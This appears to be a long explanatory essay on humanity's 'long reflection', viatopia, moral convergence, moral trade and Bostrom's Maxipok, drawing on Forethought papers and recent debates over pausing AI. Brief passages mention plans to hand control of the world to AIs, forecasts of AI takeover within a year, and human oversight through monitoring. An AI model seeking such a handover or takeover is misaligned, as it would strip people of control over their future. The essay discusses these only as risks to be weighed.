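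MacAskill favours short arrangements that people can renew. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, he imagines the leading country in AI pausing development of the most advanced systems for a month. Its leaders might then extend the pause by another month, and later by a few more. Or the country could invite representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution for a world with human-level AI, including who gets the resources of space and what rights AIs have. The representatives could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate it.

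A one-month pause is much easier to agree to than a pause of several decades, and those who decide whether to extend it will know more than anyone does now. If each term were twice as long as the one before, a pause that began with one month would pass 10,000 years in its seventeenth term. But that takes sixteen renewals, and opponents could stop the pause at any of them. If each renewal has a 90% chance of going through, the chance that all of them do is 19%.

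MacAskill points out that the same mechanism can work for a dictator. A world government that is secure for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", so the point of no return could come well before anyone has the means to rule for ever. Unlike the reflective society, the dictator can extend this period without anyone else's agreement.

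### Can safety come first?

According to the EA Forum entry, critics also say that Ord's stages cannot be separated. To remove nearly all existential risk, humanity would almost certainly have to make large, irreversible decisions about settling space, governing the world and enhancing human minds, which are the decisions the reflection was supposed to inform.

| Decision | How it could make humanity safer | What it could close off |
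|---|---|---|
| Settling space | A disaster on Earth would no longer kill everyone | Distant settlers would be hard to call back or bargain with |
| Creating a global authority | It could enforce bans on dangerous weapons | It might be impossible to remove |
| Enhancing human minds | Cleverer people might foresee dangers sooner | The people who later judge the change would themselves be products of it |

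Putting safety strictly before the search for values has a serious problem, because some questions about value come up while people are still trying to become safe. For example, whether a global authority's protection is worth the loss of independence depends on how much independence matters.

Other safety measures rule out few future choices. A stockpile of masks and vaccines protects people whatever they turn out to value, and a government can abandon it later. Humanity could start with measures like these and spend its limited time for reflection on the few that are hard to reverse. Even those would not each require a complete theory of the good. Before sending people to Mars, for example, it might be enough to know that later generations could still reach and negotiate with the settlers. Ord's own test applies to each bold step separately, so it fits this approach better than it fits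 a single long period of thinking.

### What if AI forces the choice?

Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at everything, could force people to make some decisions about values sooner. Its builders would have to decide whom it will obey, what it will refuse to do, and how it will act in situations its instructions don't cover. If safety depends on getting these decisions right, people need some answers about values before they can be safe.

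Developers can postpone part of the choice by building systems that people can correct and retrain. But someone still has to correct them, and that person's values will matter a great deal. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a dispute over plans to let AIs take charge of the world in the hope that well-designed ones would run it well. The AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak reject such plans. Barak wants people to stay in control with the help of monitoring and trustworthy AIs, but he thinks developers will fail at this on their present path. Mowshowitz sees not building superintelligence as the only plan that avoids a handover without being at least as bad.

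Humanity may not have long to decide. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at not far under 50%. He thinks it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity could pass a point of no return that year. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. These are forecasts, and Mowshowitz warns against plans that work only if everything happens in 2027. But a plan that depends on several calm centuries before anyone makes a large decision needs a fallback.

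### What can AI speed up?

AI may shorten the reflection as well as the time available for it. MacAskill now says that, with superintelligence to help, the reflection might not need to last very long in calendar time. Torges has the impression that people in the field take seriously the idea that it could last weeks or months. In his Forethought newsletter essay *How long is the long reflection?* (November 2026), he argues that this view treats two kinds of reflection as one.

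Torges calls the first kind "learning", by which he means forming more accurate beliefs about matters of fact. AI systems can produce evidence and arguments in parallel and very quickly. People could defer to the systems at once, or take longer and try to understand the results. Torges expects deference to become normal, as it already is with medical experts, because the systems will keep turning out to be right and those who trust them early will get ahead.

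It is less clear how fast AI could learn about ethics, even if there are moral facts, because moral philosophy has no reliable signal of what counts as progress. James Tillman, writing in the same newsletter, thinks that AI models gain most from extra thinking time in fields like mathematics, where partial progress is easy to recognise. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues there that theoretical research on how to align AI is hard to automate because it lacks a reliable signal of progress.

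Torges calls the second kind "becoming", which means changing what you value and how you decide. Suppose an AI scans your brain, simulates you reflecting for many years, and reports that you would end up wanting to fill the world with a particular kind of crystal. Hearing this would not make you want it. Similarly, if you wanted revenge, being told that a wiser version of you no longer did would not make you stop. Torges thinks that people's values change only through lived experience, and that this takes a lifetime, or perhaps several generations.

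He also considers an AI that simply predicts what you will choose and tells you. There are three possibilities:

- Only one prediction would still be true after you heard it. Then either you would have made that choice anyway, or hearing the prediction pushed you into it.
- You would defy any prediction. Then the AI can tell you nothing true about your choice.
- Several predictions would each come true if you heard them. Told that you will grow cynical, you do, and told that you will grow generous, you do that instead. The AI then decides your future by deciding which one to announce.

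In none of these cases has the AI done your reflecting for you.

Even if moral realism is true, someone who learns the moral facts may find them alien or repugnant and have no wish to act on them. Torges allows one exception: learning the facts is enough if anyone who truly grasps a moral fact is overwhelmingly moved by it.

This is a good argument against expecting people to change their deepest values in a few weeks, but it does not show that the reflection would take 10,000 years. Billions of people can change at the same time, so if becoming takes a lifetime or a few generations, the reflection might last decades or a couple of centuries. AI might shorten it further. Torges thinks AI could act as a mentor, coach or friend, and people sometimes learn from a good teacher in a year what would otherwise have taken them ten.

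A harder case for Torges is a mind that runs on a computer and lives through a century in a month. He replies that whoever comes out of a simulation of him is somebody else, so letting that person decide would be like letting a friend decide. This reply is weaker if some future people are digital from the start, since they would be reflecting for themselves.

Torges concludes that humanity can choose how long to reflect on its values. It could finish in months if it handed almost all of the work to AI. That may be sensible if reflection means learning, but if it means becoming different people, it would give control of the future to imagined later selves, who might want a world that people now living could neither understand nor enjoy. Torges does not rule this out, but he is unsure that it would be right, because he would have to live in that world with the values he has today.

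### Aiming for a good position

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, which Forethought published as *Viatopia*, MacAskill treats the long reflection as only one way to organise a viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future. He contrasts aiming for viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians decide what the ideal society would be and aim for it, but many of their ideals, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, have looked dreadful to later generations, and MacAskill expects ours would too. Supporters of what Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering" and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism" fix the most urgent problem, then the next, without any picture of where society should end up. MacAskill sees much merit in this, but he thinks it will not be enough when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once and people have to rank them.

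The three approaches might deal with mining rights in space differently. A utopian would allocate the rights to suit the ideal society. A piecemeal reformer would wait for a dispute and settle it. A viatopian might grant leases that run out after twenty years, so that people who know more by then can decide again. The viatopian aims to build up the societal primary goods on MacAskill's list, such as abundance and peace, while keeping the society able to change direction. MacAskill also wants the society's institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

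MacAskill also defines a viatopia formally, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. He defines a best feasible outcome as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. An outcome is the whole history of a society, so someone who thinks the process matters can deny that a benevolent dictator's paradise is near-best.

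The definition of viatopia doesn't always match MacAskill's list of primary goods. If a best feasible outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a society with a 52% chance of the first and a 48% chance of the second has an expected value of 52, so it counts as a viatopia, even though the list includes very low catastrophic risk. A society certain to reach a future worth 45 does not count, though many people would prefer to live in it. Applying the definition also requires a theory of what is valuable, which the society is still supposed to be looking for, so in practice people would have to rely on the list.

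Several readers found the list too vague to guide choices. David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia, and noted that MacAskill had not mentioned concentrations of power or wealth. Another commenter, Simon, asked for cases where viatopians and piecemeal reformers would act differently, since both want peace and prosperity.

Simon also suggested that competitive markets might be a viatopia, if governments prevented monopolies and taxed harmful side effects. Ord replied that the standard theorem about ideal markets shows only that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A world in which one person has a wonderful life and eight billion are miserable can pass that test. Simon agreed that redistribution would be important too. MacAskill mentions another candidate, Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue their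 own visions and anyone may leave. If worldwide deliberation, well-regulated markets and a patchwork of communities can all count as viatopia, the word is little help in choosing between them.

MacAskill wants deliberation in which better arguments win over time. Wei Dai's more basic objection is that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Dai thinks that most people lack the ability or philosophical training to reflect well on their values, that moral views are partly a way of competing for status, and that AI will probably make things worse, or at least not improve them enough. He believes progress may require a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one so convincing that everyone accepts it. That requirement may be too strict, since courts and scientific journals work tolerably well without a complete theory of good reasoning, although their mistakes are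 usually easier to discover than moral ones.

MacAskill's list counts against any permanent decision that people could make temporary without losing much, as with the mining leases. It is much less useful when the goods on it conflict. Faster AI development might bring abundance sooner and raise the risk of catastrophe, and the list gives no way to decide how much extra risk to accept for earlier abundance. Tristan Katz, another commenter, thinks the priority should be to delay superintelligence until people can make it safe, and worries that attractive visions of what comes afterwards will distract from this.

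### Reflection without an end

Both Ord's sequence and MacAskill's waystation suggest a time when humanity will have thought enough. In *thinking (ever better) will continue*, the blogger kaarelh questions whether history could naturally divide into 100,000 years of working things out, during which ethics largely "gets solved", and a later age of acting on the answers. New activities raise new questions, such as what we owe to digital minds, which nobody had to ask before people began to think about building them.

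In 2024, Cotton-Barratt proposed a different target, "good reflective governance", in which decision-makers keep examining their aims and correcting their mistakes. If something pushed society off course, its institutions would tend to bring it back. Stocker's question about why anyone would stop reflecting is not a problem for this proposal, since nobody plans to stop. People could also build, trade and explore while they reflected, so Hanson's complaint about a frozen society would mostly no longer apply.

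The drawback is that irreversible steps never become safe. A society in the basin would still have to decide whether to let settlers leave for another star, knowing that its views might change after they had gone. It would also have to stay in the basin. If people can amend their charter, they can correct mistakes, but a majority can also abolish the courts or the free press that made correction possible. MacAskill's stability requirement is meant to prevent this, but the more firmly a society protects its methods of reflection, the harder they are to fix if they turn out to be bad.

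Good reflective governance requires less at the start than Ord's plan does. Humanity would need enough time to build institutions that were good enough to improve themselves, but it would not need to make itself safe for 10,000 years before it began.

### Can we buy time?

A recent decision by the AI company Anthropic suggests how hard it is to gain time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers should slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He announced a delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November). Anthropic postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026, carried by WSOC-TV). Amodei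 said that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

The forecaster Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project responded the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Using the project's model, he estimated that the six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

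Amodei expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to make later models more capable. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period, and he suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period throughout the period of rapid progress | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
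| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and the last two rows rest on the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. Still, they suggest that the kind of delay matters as much as its length. At the rate for the pretraining delay, postponing training by about 17 years would gain one year.

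Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers tend to be within a few months of one another and usually lead their Chinese rivals by six to twelve months at most. These short leads are also a problem for MacAskill's renewable pause. If a leading country paused for one month, then two, then four, it would have used up seven months. Another eight months would use up even a twelve-month lead, so by then the country would need an agreement with its rivals.

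Lifland therefore wants more than Amodei. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China the United States was serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, he does not want to lose benefits such as new medicines, and he believes careful companies can build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains that last belief, and asks him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone relevant joined it.

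Amodei intends to use the six weeks for security and alignment, which belong to the first stage of Ord's sequence. The plan includes no time for asking what people should want from AI. But philosophers, survey researchers and citizens' assemblies can work on that question before any pause, and the more they do beforehand, the better people could use even a one-month pause.

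## Would a surviving civilisation reach a very good future anyway?

Even a short pause could give people time to think about values, but this is worth doing only if it could change how the future turns out. If any civilisation that avoids disaster will eventually work out what is good and do it, a foundation concerned with the long run should give nearly all its money to the security group, because the research institute would only make discoveries slightly sooner than people would have made them anyway. But if survivors might settle for a future only a tenth as good as it could have been, helping them choose better could matter as much as keeping them alive.

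*Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Assadi, separates these two ways of improving the future. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* the expected value of the future if we avoid it. If an action changes *P* from *P*₀ to *P*₁ and *K* from *K*₀ to *K*₁, it raises expected value by

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The part before the plus sign is the action's "existential impact", which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The part after it is the "trajectory impact", which comes from improving the futures without a catastrophe. For the world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes the future 5% less valuable, the existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5, so the total is −4. Under Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, only the existential impact matters.

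Dichotomy is the claim that, whatever we do, nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to a single high value. If it were true, trajectory impact would always be tiny, and ignoring it would do little harm. Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that they do, but think the arguments for Dichotomy deserve a proper answer.

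### Would survivors converge on the good?

Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to gravity, where an object that comes close enough to a planet goes into orbit or hits it. Similarly, a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might keep learning and correcting its mistakes until it achieved 90%.

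An immortal dictator who does not care what is good is a problem for this view, because a ruler without rivals faces no competitive pressure and could turn society into almost anything. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, reports that a surprising number of early readers nevertheless thought a dictator would have a good chance of creating a great future.

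Those readers could argue that greater wealth will lead people to spend more of it altruistically. People gain less from each extra dollar they spend on themselves, but saving the thousandth child does as much good as saving the first. Suppose someone's satisfaction equals the square root of the dollars they spend on themselves plus a thousandth of the dollars they spend on a moral aim. They will spend their first $250,000 on themselves and everything above that on the moral aim. With $1 billion, they will give away 99.975% of it, although they care about the aim only slightly. Advanced AI could make the people who control the future millions of times richer than we are, so they might spend most of their money on moral aims even if they are only weakly altruistic.

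But some selfish wants may never run out. A person might always want to live twice as long as they already have, or to collect more galaxies. Others might want more than their rivals have, which no amount of wealth can give to everyone. People with moral aims can also be mistaken, and might spend their wealth on endless temples to a god who does not exist. Forethought points out that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which is about 6% of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion would earn at a real return of 5%. This is only weak evidence about how people a million times richer would behave, especially as some billionaires plan to give more later.

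People already agree on a lot, such as the value of health and prosperity. But these things help with almost any aim, so the agreement may not last once people can pursue their ultimate aims directly. Forethought compares this to two people walking from the same spot, who are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

Past moral progress is also weaker evidence than it looks that the future will go well. We approve of the values that prevailed, but different ones might have prevailed if China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War. Even if the progress was real, much of it came from people who protested against their own mistreatment. Humans kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't protest. Digital workers wouldn't protest either if they were designed to enjoy their servitude.

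AI might help where protest cannot. Bostrom has suggested that human brains are badly suited to philosophy, and compares our greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and find new arguments, but people would not have to follow their advice. Someone might suspect that, after countless years of reflection, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, and still buy their partner birthday presents. Forethought expects many people to reject such conclusions, or to choose advisers who share their assumptions, as politicians do now.

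Forethought's main argument against convergence applies whether or not there are moral facts. People may ignore moral facts if they exist, and reflection may lead people to different values if they don't. To converge, even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. But rough agreement would be enough if many different societies would be nearly as good as possible.

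### Would an ordinary utopia be good enough?

MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures, and they settle conflicts by bargaining instead of going to war. Science advances safely, nature recovers, and animals and artificial beings suffer very little.

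Common-sense utopia sounds close to the best we could hope for. Most people would not exchange it for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better, however good that might be. If they are right, value seems to have a ceiling, with common-sense utopia fairly near it. Many other surviving societies might be near it too, in which case Dichotomy would be roughly true. A ceiling also limits which gambles are worth taking, as in the saturation view.

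However, the ceiling must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it, but high enough that today's world is not near it already. If it applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains many alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. A short enough piece of a curve is almost straight, so twice as much good from us would still be worth about twice as much. What we should do today would also depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens lived, which seems absurd.

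Suffering is a bigger problem because badness does not appear to have a limit. A future with ten times as many beings in excruciating pain would seem about ten times as bad. Terrible futures could then differ enormously in value, and making one less terrible could be worth a great deal. This is also awkward for anyone who uses the ceiling on goodness to defend work on survival. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If utopia around one star is almost as good as things can get, a future that fills every system with agony would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. A chance of this greater than one in 10²² would be enough to make extinction preferable to survival.

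In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call a moral view "easygoing" if a wide range of futures come close to the best feasible one, and "fussy" if few do. They count a future as "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future. On most of the views they examine, this standard is hard to meet.

| View of value | What a mostly great future requires |
|---|---|
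| No ceiling, and value grows in proportion to resources | Using most of the resources in 20 billion galaxies in nearly the best way |
| A ceiling on the value of the whole universe | Much the same, because humanity's share is so small |
| A ceiling on what humanity adds, with good and bad counted separately | Almost no suffering, since one star system full of it could be too much |
| A ceiling on what humanity adds, after subtracting bad from good | A modest surplus of good over bad |

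Only the view in the last row is easygoing, and it has a strange implication. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out a million galaxies of happiness, adding a single utopian solar system would raise the value of the whole from zero to nearly the maximum.

The table is evidence against easy optimism, but it isn't conclusive. Someone may be more confident that common-sense utopia is nearly ideal than in any theory that says it isn't. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves find it odd to prefer a 60% chance of an ideal future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guaranteed wonderful future.

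### How much could one mistake cost?

A utopia could have a serious flaw that its inhabitants do not notice. They might, for example, own digital minds and treat them as software, when those minds could have had much better lives. If they gave digital minds the vote, those minds might soon outnumber them, and a future without human values might be a disaster too. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such questions often have no safe answer that is acceptable on most reasonable moral views.

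In their simplest model, the value of the future is the product of several factors, each scored between 0 and 1. With five factors, a society that scores 0.9 on four and 0.05 on the fifth has an average score of 0.73, but the value of its future is only 0.03. If every score is equally likely and the factors are independent, the expected value of the future is about 0.03. One future in a thousand exceeds 0.48. If we treat that as the best feasible level, only about 1.5% of futures are mostly great.

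The factors might not be independent, though. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well will probably handle other moral questions well too. If all five scores always rose and fell together, about 13% of futures would be mostly great. The result also depends on multiplying the scores. Someone who values total happiness would naturally multiply happiness by population, but someone else might add beauty and justice as separate benefits. If the value of the future were the average of the five scores, no single failure could reduce it by more than a fifth of the maximum.

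Moorhouse argues in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that a future with a minute fraction of the possible value could still be wildly better than the present. MacAskill makes a similar point in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), using Cockaigne, the land of plenty in medieval myth. A medieval peasant might think that people in rich countries now live there, yet our societies are still far from perfect.

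### What if the best is vastly better than everything else?

Another argument for Dichotomy doesn't depend on convergence or a ceiling. One use of resources might produce far more value than any other that people are likely to choose. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the product of this ideal use "valorium". For a hedonist, it might be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. If the other worthwhile uses are on average less than a thousandth as good, a civilisation that doesn't make valorium creates almost no value compared with one that does.

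This version of Dichotomy would give little reason to concentrate on survival in the ordinary sense. Happy, peaceful societies that never discovered valorium would be in the near-worthless group, so settling permanently for one of them would be an existential catastrophe. To prevent that, people would have to find out what valorium was and want to make it, so the research institute's work would be essential to reducing existential risk.

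The fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless does little to support the premise. MacAskill and Assadi reply that almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, but General Motors makes cars reliably. We would need to know which uses of matter future people are likely to choose, and evidence on how intense human pleasures can become is of little help with that. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

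### Why the future may be partly good

Even if valorium exists, different groups may divide up space and only some of them may produce it. If the groups that do control 30% of the resources, the future will have roughly 30% of the possible value. Raising their share to 31% would improve the future without changing the chance of an existential catastrophe. Individuals may also divide their own wealth between selfish and moral aims. MacAskill and Assadi see this division of resources as one of two general reasons to reject Dichotomy.

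The number of groups affects how much the value of the future could vary. If two equally large groups each have an even chance of choosing well, the future could have 0%, 50% or 100% of the possible value. With a thousand such groups choosing independently, there is about a 95% chance that it would have between 47% and 53%. Nearly all surviving futures would then be similar in value, so something close to Dichotomy would hold again. But real groups would have a common history and perhaps similar AI advisers, so changing these early could affect all the groups at once.

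The other general reason to doubt Dichotomy is uncertainty. Suppose you give equal credence to a view on which every future has either 0% or 100% of the possible value and a view on which futures are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Averaging the views spreads half the probability evenly across that range, so Dichotomy no longer holds.

But this assumes that the best future is worth the same amount on both views. If it is a thousand times better on the view that supports Dichotomy, that view may dominate the average. MacAskill and Assadi concede that this could happen with valorium, on some methods of comparing moral views. They object that the same reasoning would give even more weight to a view on which valorium is a hundred thousand times better than other goods, and more still to one on which it is ten billion times better. Unless your confidence in these views falls quickly enough as the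 multiples grow, the most extreme views always dominate. This is a reason to distrust those methods, but it doesn't show which method is right.

An example from Moorhouse and MacAskill shows how much the choice of scale can matter. They give equal credence to three views.

| View | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling or floor | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | −1 |
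| A ceiling and a floor | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| A ceiling but no floor | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −10,000 |

A cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. On the scales in the table, the cautious plan has an average value of 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333.

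However, the two views without a floor both count suffering without limit, so it seems natural to assume that they agree on how bad the worst future is. That means multiplying everything in the first row by 10,000, which makes the cautious plan worth about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667. The ranking reverses although no probability has changed. Anyone who says that moral uncertainty favours safety, or that it favours ambition, is therefore relying on a choice of scale that they need to defend.

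### Could people trade their way to a good future?

People who never agree on what is good might still give one another most of what they want. Suppose most people would be content with a common-sense utopia throughout the Milky Way, while a few utilitarians want to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the utilitarians have all the other galaxies. Each side would get a future very close to its ideal. In other cases, people might combine their goals. For example, a hedonist and an objective list theorist might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise.

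Forethought considers such moral trade the most likely way to hit a narrow target. It might work even if only a small minority understood what was good and wanted to promote it, and AI could help by finding deals and enforcing contracts. But trade works best when people want different things, or when some people are easy to satisfy. Two groups have little to offer each other if both see no limit to the value of more resources and each wants every galaxy for a different, very specific purpose, such as building temples to its own god.

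Bargaining also lets people blackmail others by threatening to cause suffering. On views that weigh suffering heavily, carrying out even a few of these threats could destroy most of the future's value. If nobody carries them out, Forethought expects trade to produce a mostly great future on every view it considers except those on which value has no upper limit.

Trade can also fail when people who hold the correct moral view lack power. A small ruling group may include none of them, and a majority may ban something that a minority considers supremely valuable. Optimism about trade therefore depends on political conditions that survival alone does not guarantee.

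### Paying for what everyone values a little

Trade can achieve more when people with different private aims also share a moral one. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of themselves or with happy civilisations that everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of civilisations, and barely values other people's copies. Acting separately, each person makes copies. If they all agree to create civilisations instead, each loses one galaxy of copies but gains a million galaxies of civilisations, which together are worth a thousand times as much to that person.

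Shared aims of this kind are called moral public goods. The paper also works through a case with $100 trillion to spend. Each person in it wants some ordinary comforts, and values a dollar spent on copies of themselves 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

| Who controls the money | Ordinary comforts | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
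| Ten billion people who do not cooperate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people who cooperate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

If people cooperate, every dollar a person gives up adds $10 billion to the shared good, enough to outweigh their strong preference for copies. In this model, fairly selfish people who share power produce far more of the shared good than an equally selfish dictator would. What people's shared values are also matters more in the model than how altruistic they are.

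Everyone would prefer others to pay for a shared good. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs removes this temptation, but a single refusal stops it. If each of a million people is independently 99.999% likely to sign, the chance that they all do is about 1 in 22,000. A contract that needs only 90% of them is more likely to take effect, but it encourages people to leave the paying to others. With advanced technology, people might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to pay. Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax people to fund what they vote for.

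A more speculative proposal assumes the universe is large enough to contain many beings who reason as we do. If you choose the shared good, that is evidence that they choose it too. Someone who accepts this reasoning can't expect to be selfish and still benefit from the others' generosity, because the others would probably be selfish as well.

All of this depends on what people want. Many donors seem to give a fixed share of their income however much good each dollar does, so they would not give more if cooperation made their money go further. If private wants are easy to satisfy completely, a dictator might fund more of the shared good than a society of equals would, since only one person's wants would have to be satisfied first. People may also cooperate on a narrower aim. A nationalist who values the nation's good a hundred times as much as humanity's would do better to join a billion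 compatriots in funding the first than ten billion people in funding the second. And some widely shared aims are bad, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively.

### Is it up to us?

The future might fall far short of the best possible one and still be hard to improve. If you think there is a 10% chance that survivors will flourish, you might think the outcome is open. Or you might be 90% sure that flourishing is practically impossible and 10% sure that it is practically guaranteed, in which case hardly anything you do will make a difference. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?*, which Carlo Leonardo Attubato and Moorhouse published in January 2026, models this uncertainty. On its numbers, work on flourishing looks about half as promising as it would if the outcome were known to be open.

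The model also suggests that when several factors multiply, you should work on one as if you were optimistic about the others. Someone trying to prevent extinction should therefore picture a world in which survivors do well, because preventing extinction achieves most there. The model also suggests preferring, all else equal, problems whose difficulty you know more about. This may favour work on survival, if we have a better idea of how to stop a pandemic than of how to improve a civilisation's values.

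Future people may also be better able than we are to decide what is good, since they will have more evidence and better tools for thinking. A reply in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* suggests that a pause to study such questions might be ten times as useful once AI can help. Moorhouse agrees that someone can coherently be unsure what is valuable and trust later generations to find it, though he and MacAskill doubt that this trust is as safe as it seems. Better knowledge helps only if the people in charge want to use it and earlier decisions have left them free to. The prospect of better knowledge is a good reason to leave many moral questions to our descendants, but we also have reason to care who will answer them and how much choice they will have.

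A defender of Bostrom can also adopt a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which some futures are partly good but most lock-ins that take us away from the best outcomes would lose more than 90% of the possible value. Those lock-ins would count as existential catastrophes, so preventing them is already part of following Maxipok. An equal division of space between good and indifferent groups would be an exception, but Maxipok is a rule of thumb and can have exceptions.

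The weaker claim is harder to refute, and the argument that one mistake can ruin a future gives it some support. But in the five-factor model, permanently fixing one factor at a random level removes more than 90% of the value only one time in ten, and half of it on average. The claim therefore needs evidence that the mistakes we are likely to lock in are unusually severe.

Maxipok's defenders can also argue that it is easier to follow than the alternatives. Rival governments may agree not to do things that could kill everyone, but they are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions should last for ever. Critics who want to replace Maxipok need to offer another rule that people can use, as well as examples in which Maxipok gives the wrong answer. Still, Maxipok gives no guidance about a lock-in that would reduce the future's value by 5% or 40%. If such lock-ins are common, following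 Maxipok could lead people to neglect some of the best opportunities to improve the long run.

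## Can protection against extinction entrench authoritarian rule?

Some ways of preventing extinction could make the future slightly but permanently worse, a kind of loss that doesn't count under Maxipok. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, countries could form a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make all later civilisation 5% less valuable. If a future with neither problem is worth 1, forming the government has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05. Countries should therefore refuse, although Maxipok implies they should accept. They should accept if the risk of extinction is above 5%, or if the loss of value is below 1%.

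| Change to the example | Value if countries refuse | Value if they accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| The risk is 10% instead of 1% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Without the government, the 1% risk returns every century for ten centuries | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| The government's effects last for 1,000 years of a million-year future | 0.99 | 0.99995 |
| If humans die out, an equally good civilisation has a 75% chance of replacing them | 0.9975 | 0.95 |

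The 75% figure comes from MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives aliens about an even chance of settling our part of space. That leaves about a 25% chance that nobody would replace us. These estimates fit an engineered pandemic that killed only humans well, and the risk would then have to exceed 20% to justify the government. For anyone who expects the replacements to be much worse than us, the threshold is closer to 5%.

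It also matters how the 5% is lost. Suppose the government has a 95% chance of doing no harm and a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny worth nothing. Accepting the government is again worth 0.95. But a permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe, so accepting now lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.99 to 0.95, and refusing is also the right choice under Maxipok. The rule leads to the wrong choice only when the lasting harm is too mild to count as a catastrophe. Many people mainly fear that a tyrant will capture a world state, and Maxipok already takes that risk into account.

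### When survival might require surveillance

The risk may be much higher than 1%. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments might have tried to ban nuclear physics, but sooner or later somebody would have leaked or rediscovered the secret, and governments could not have confiscated all the glass and metal. In the version he calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live with informers, police raids and on-the-spot executions for possessing banned materials.

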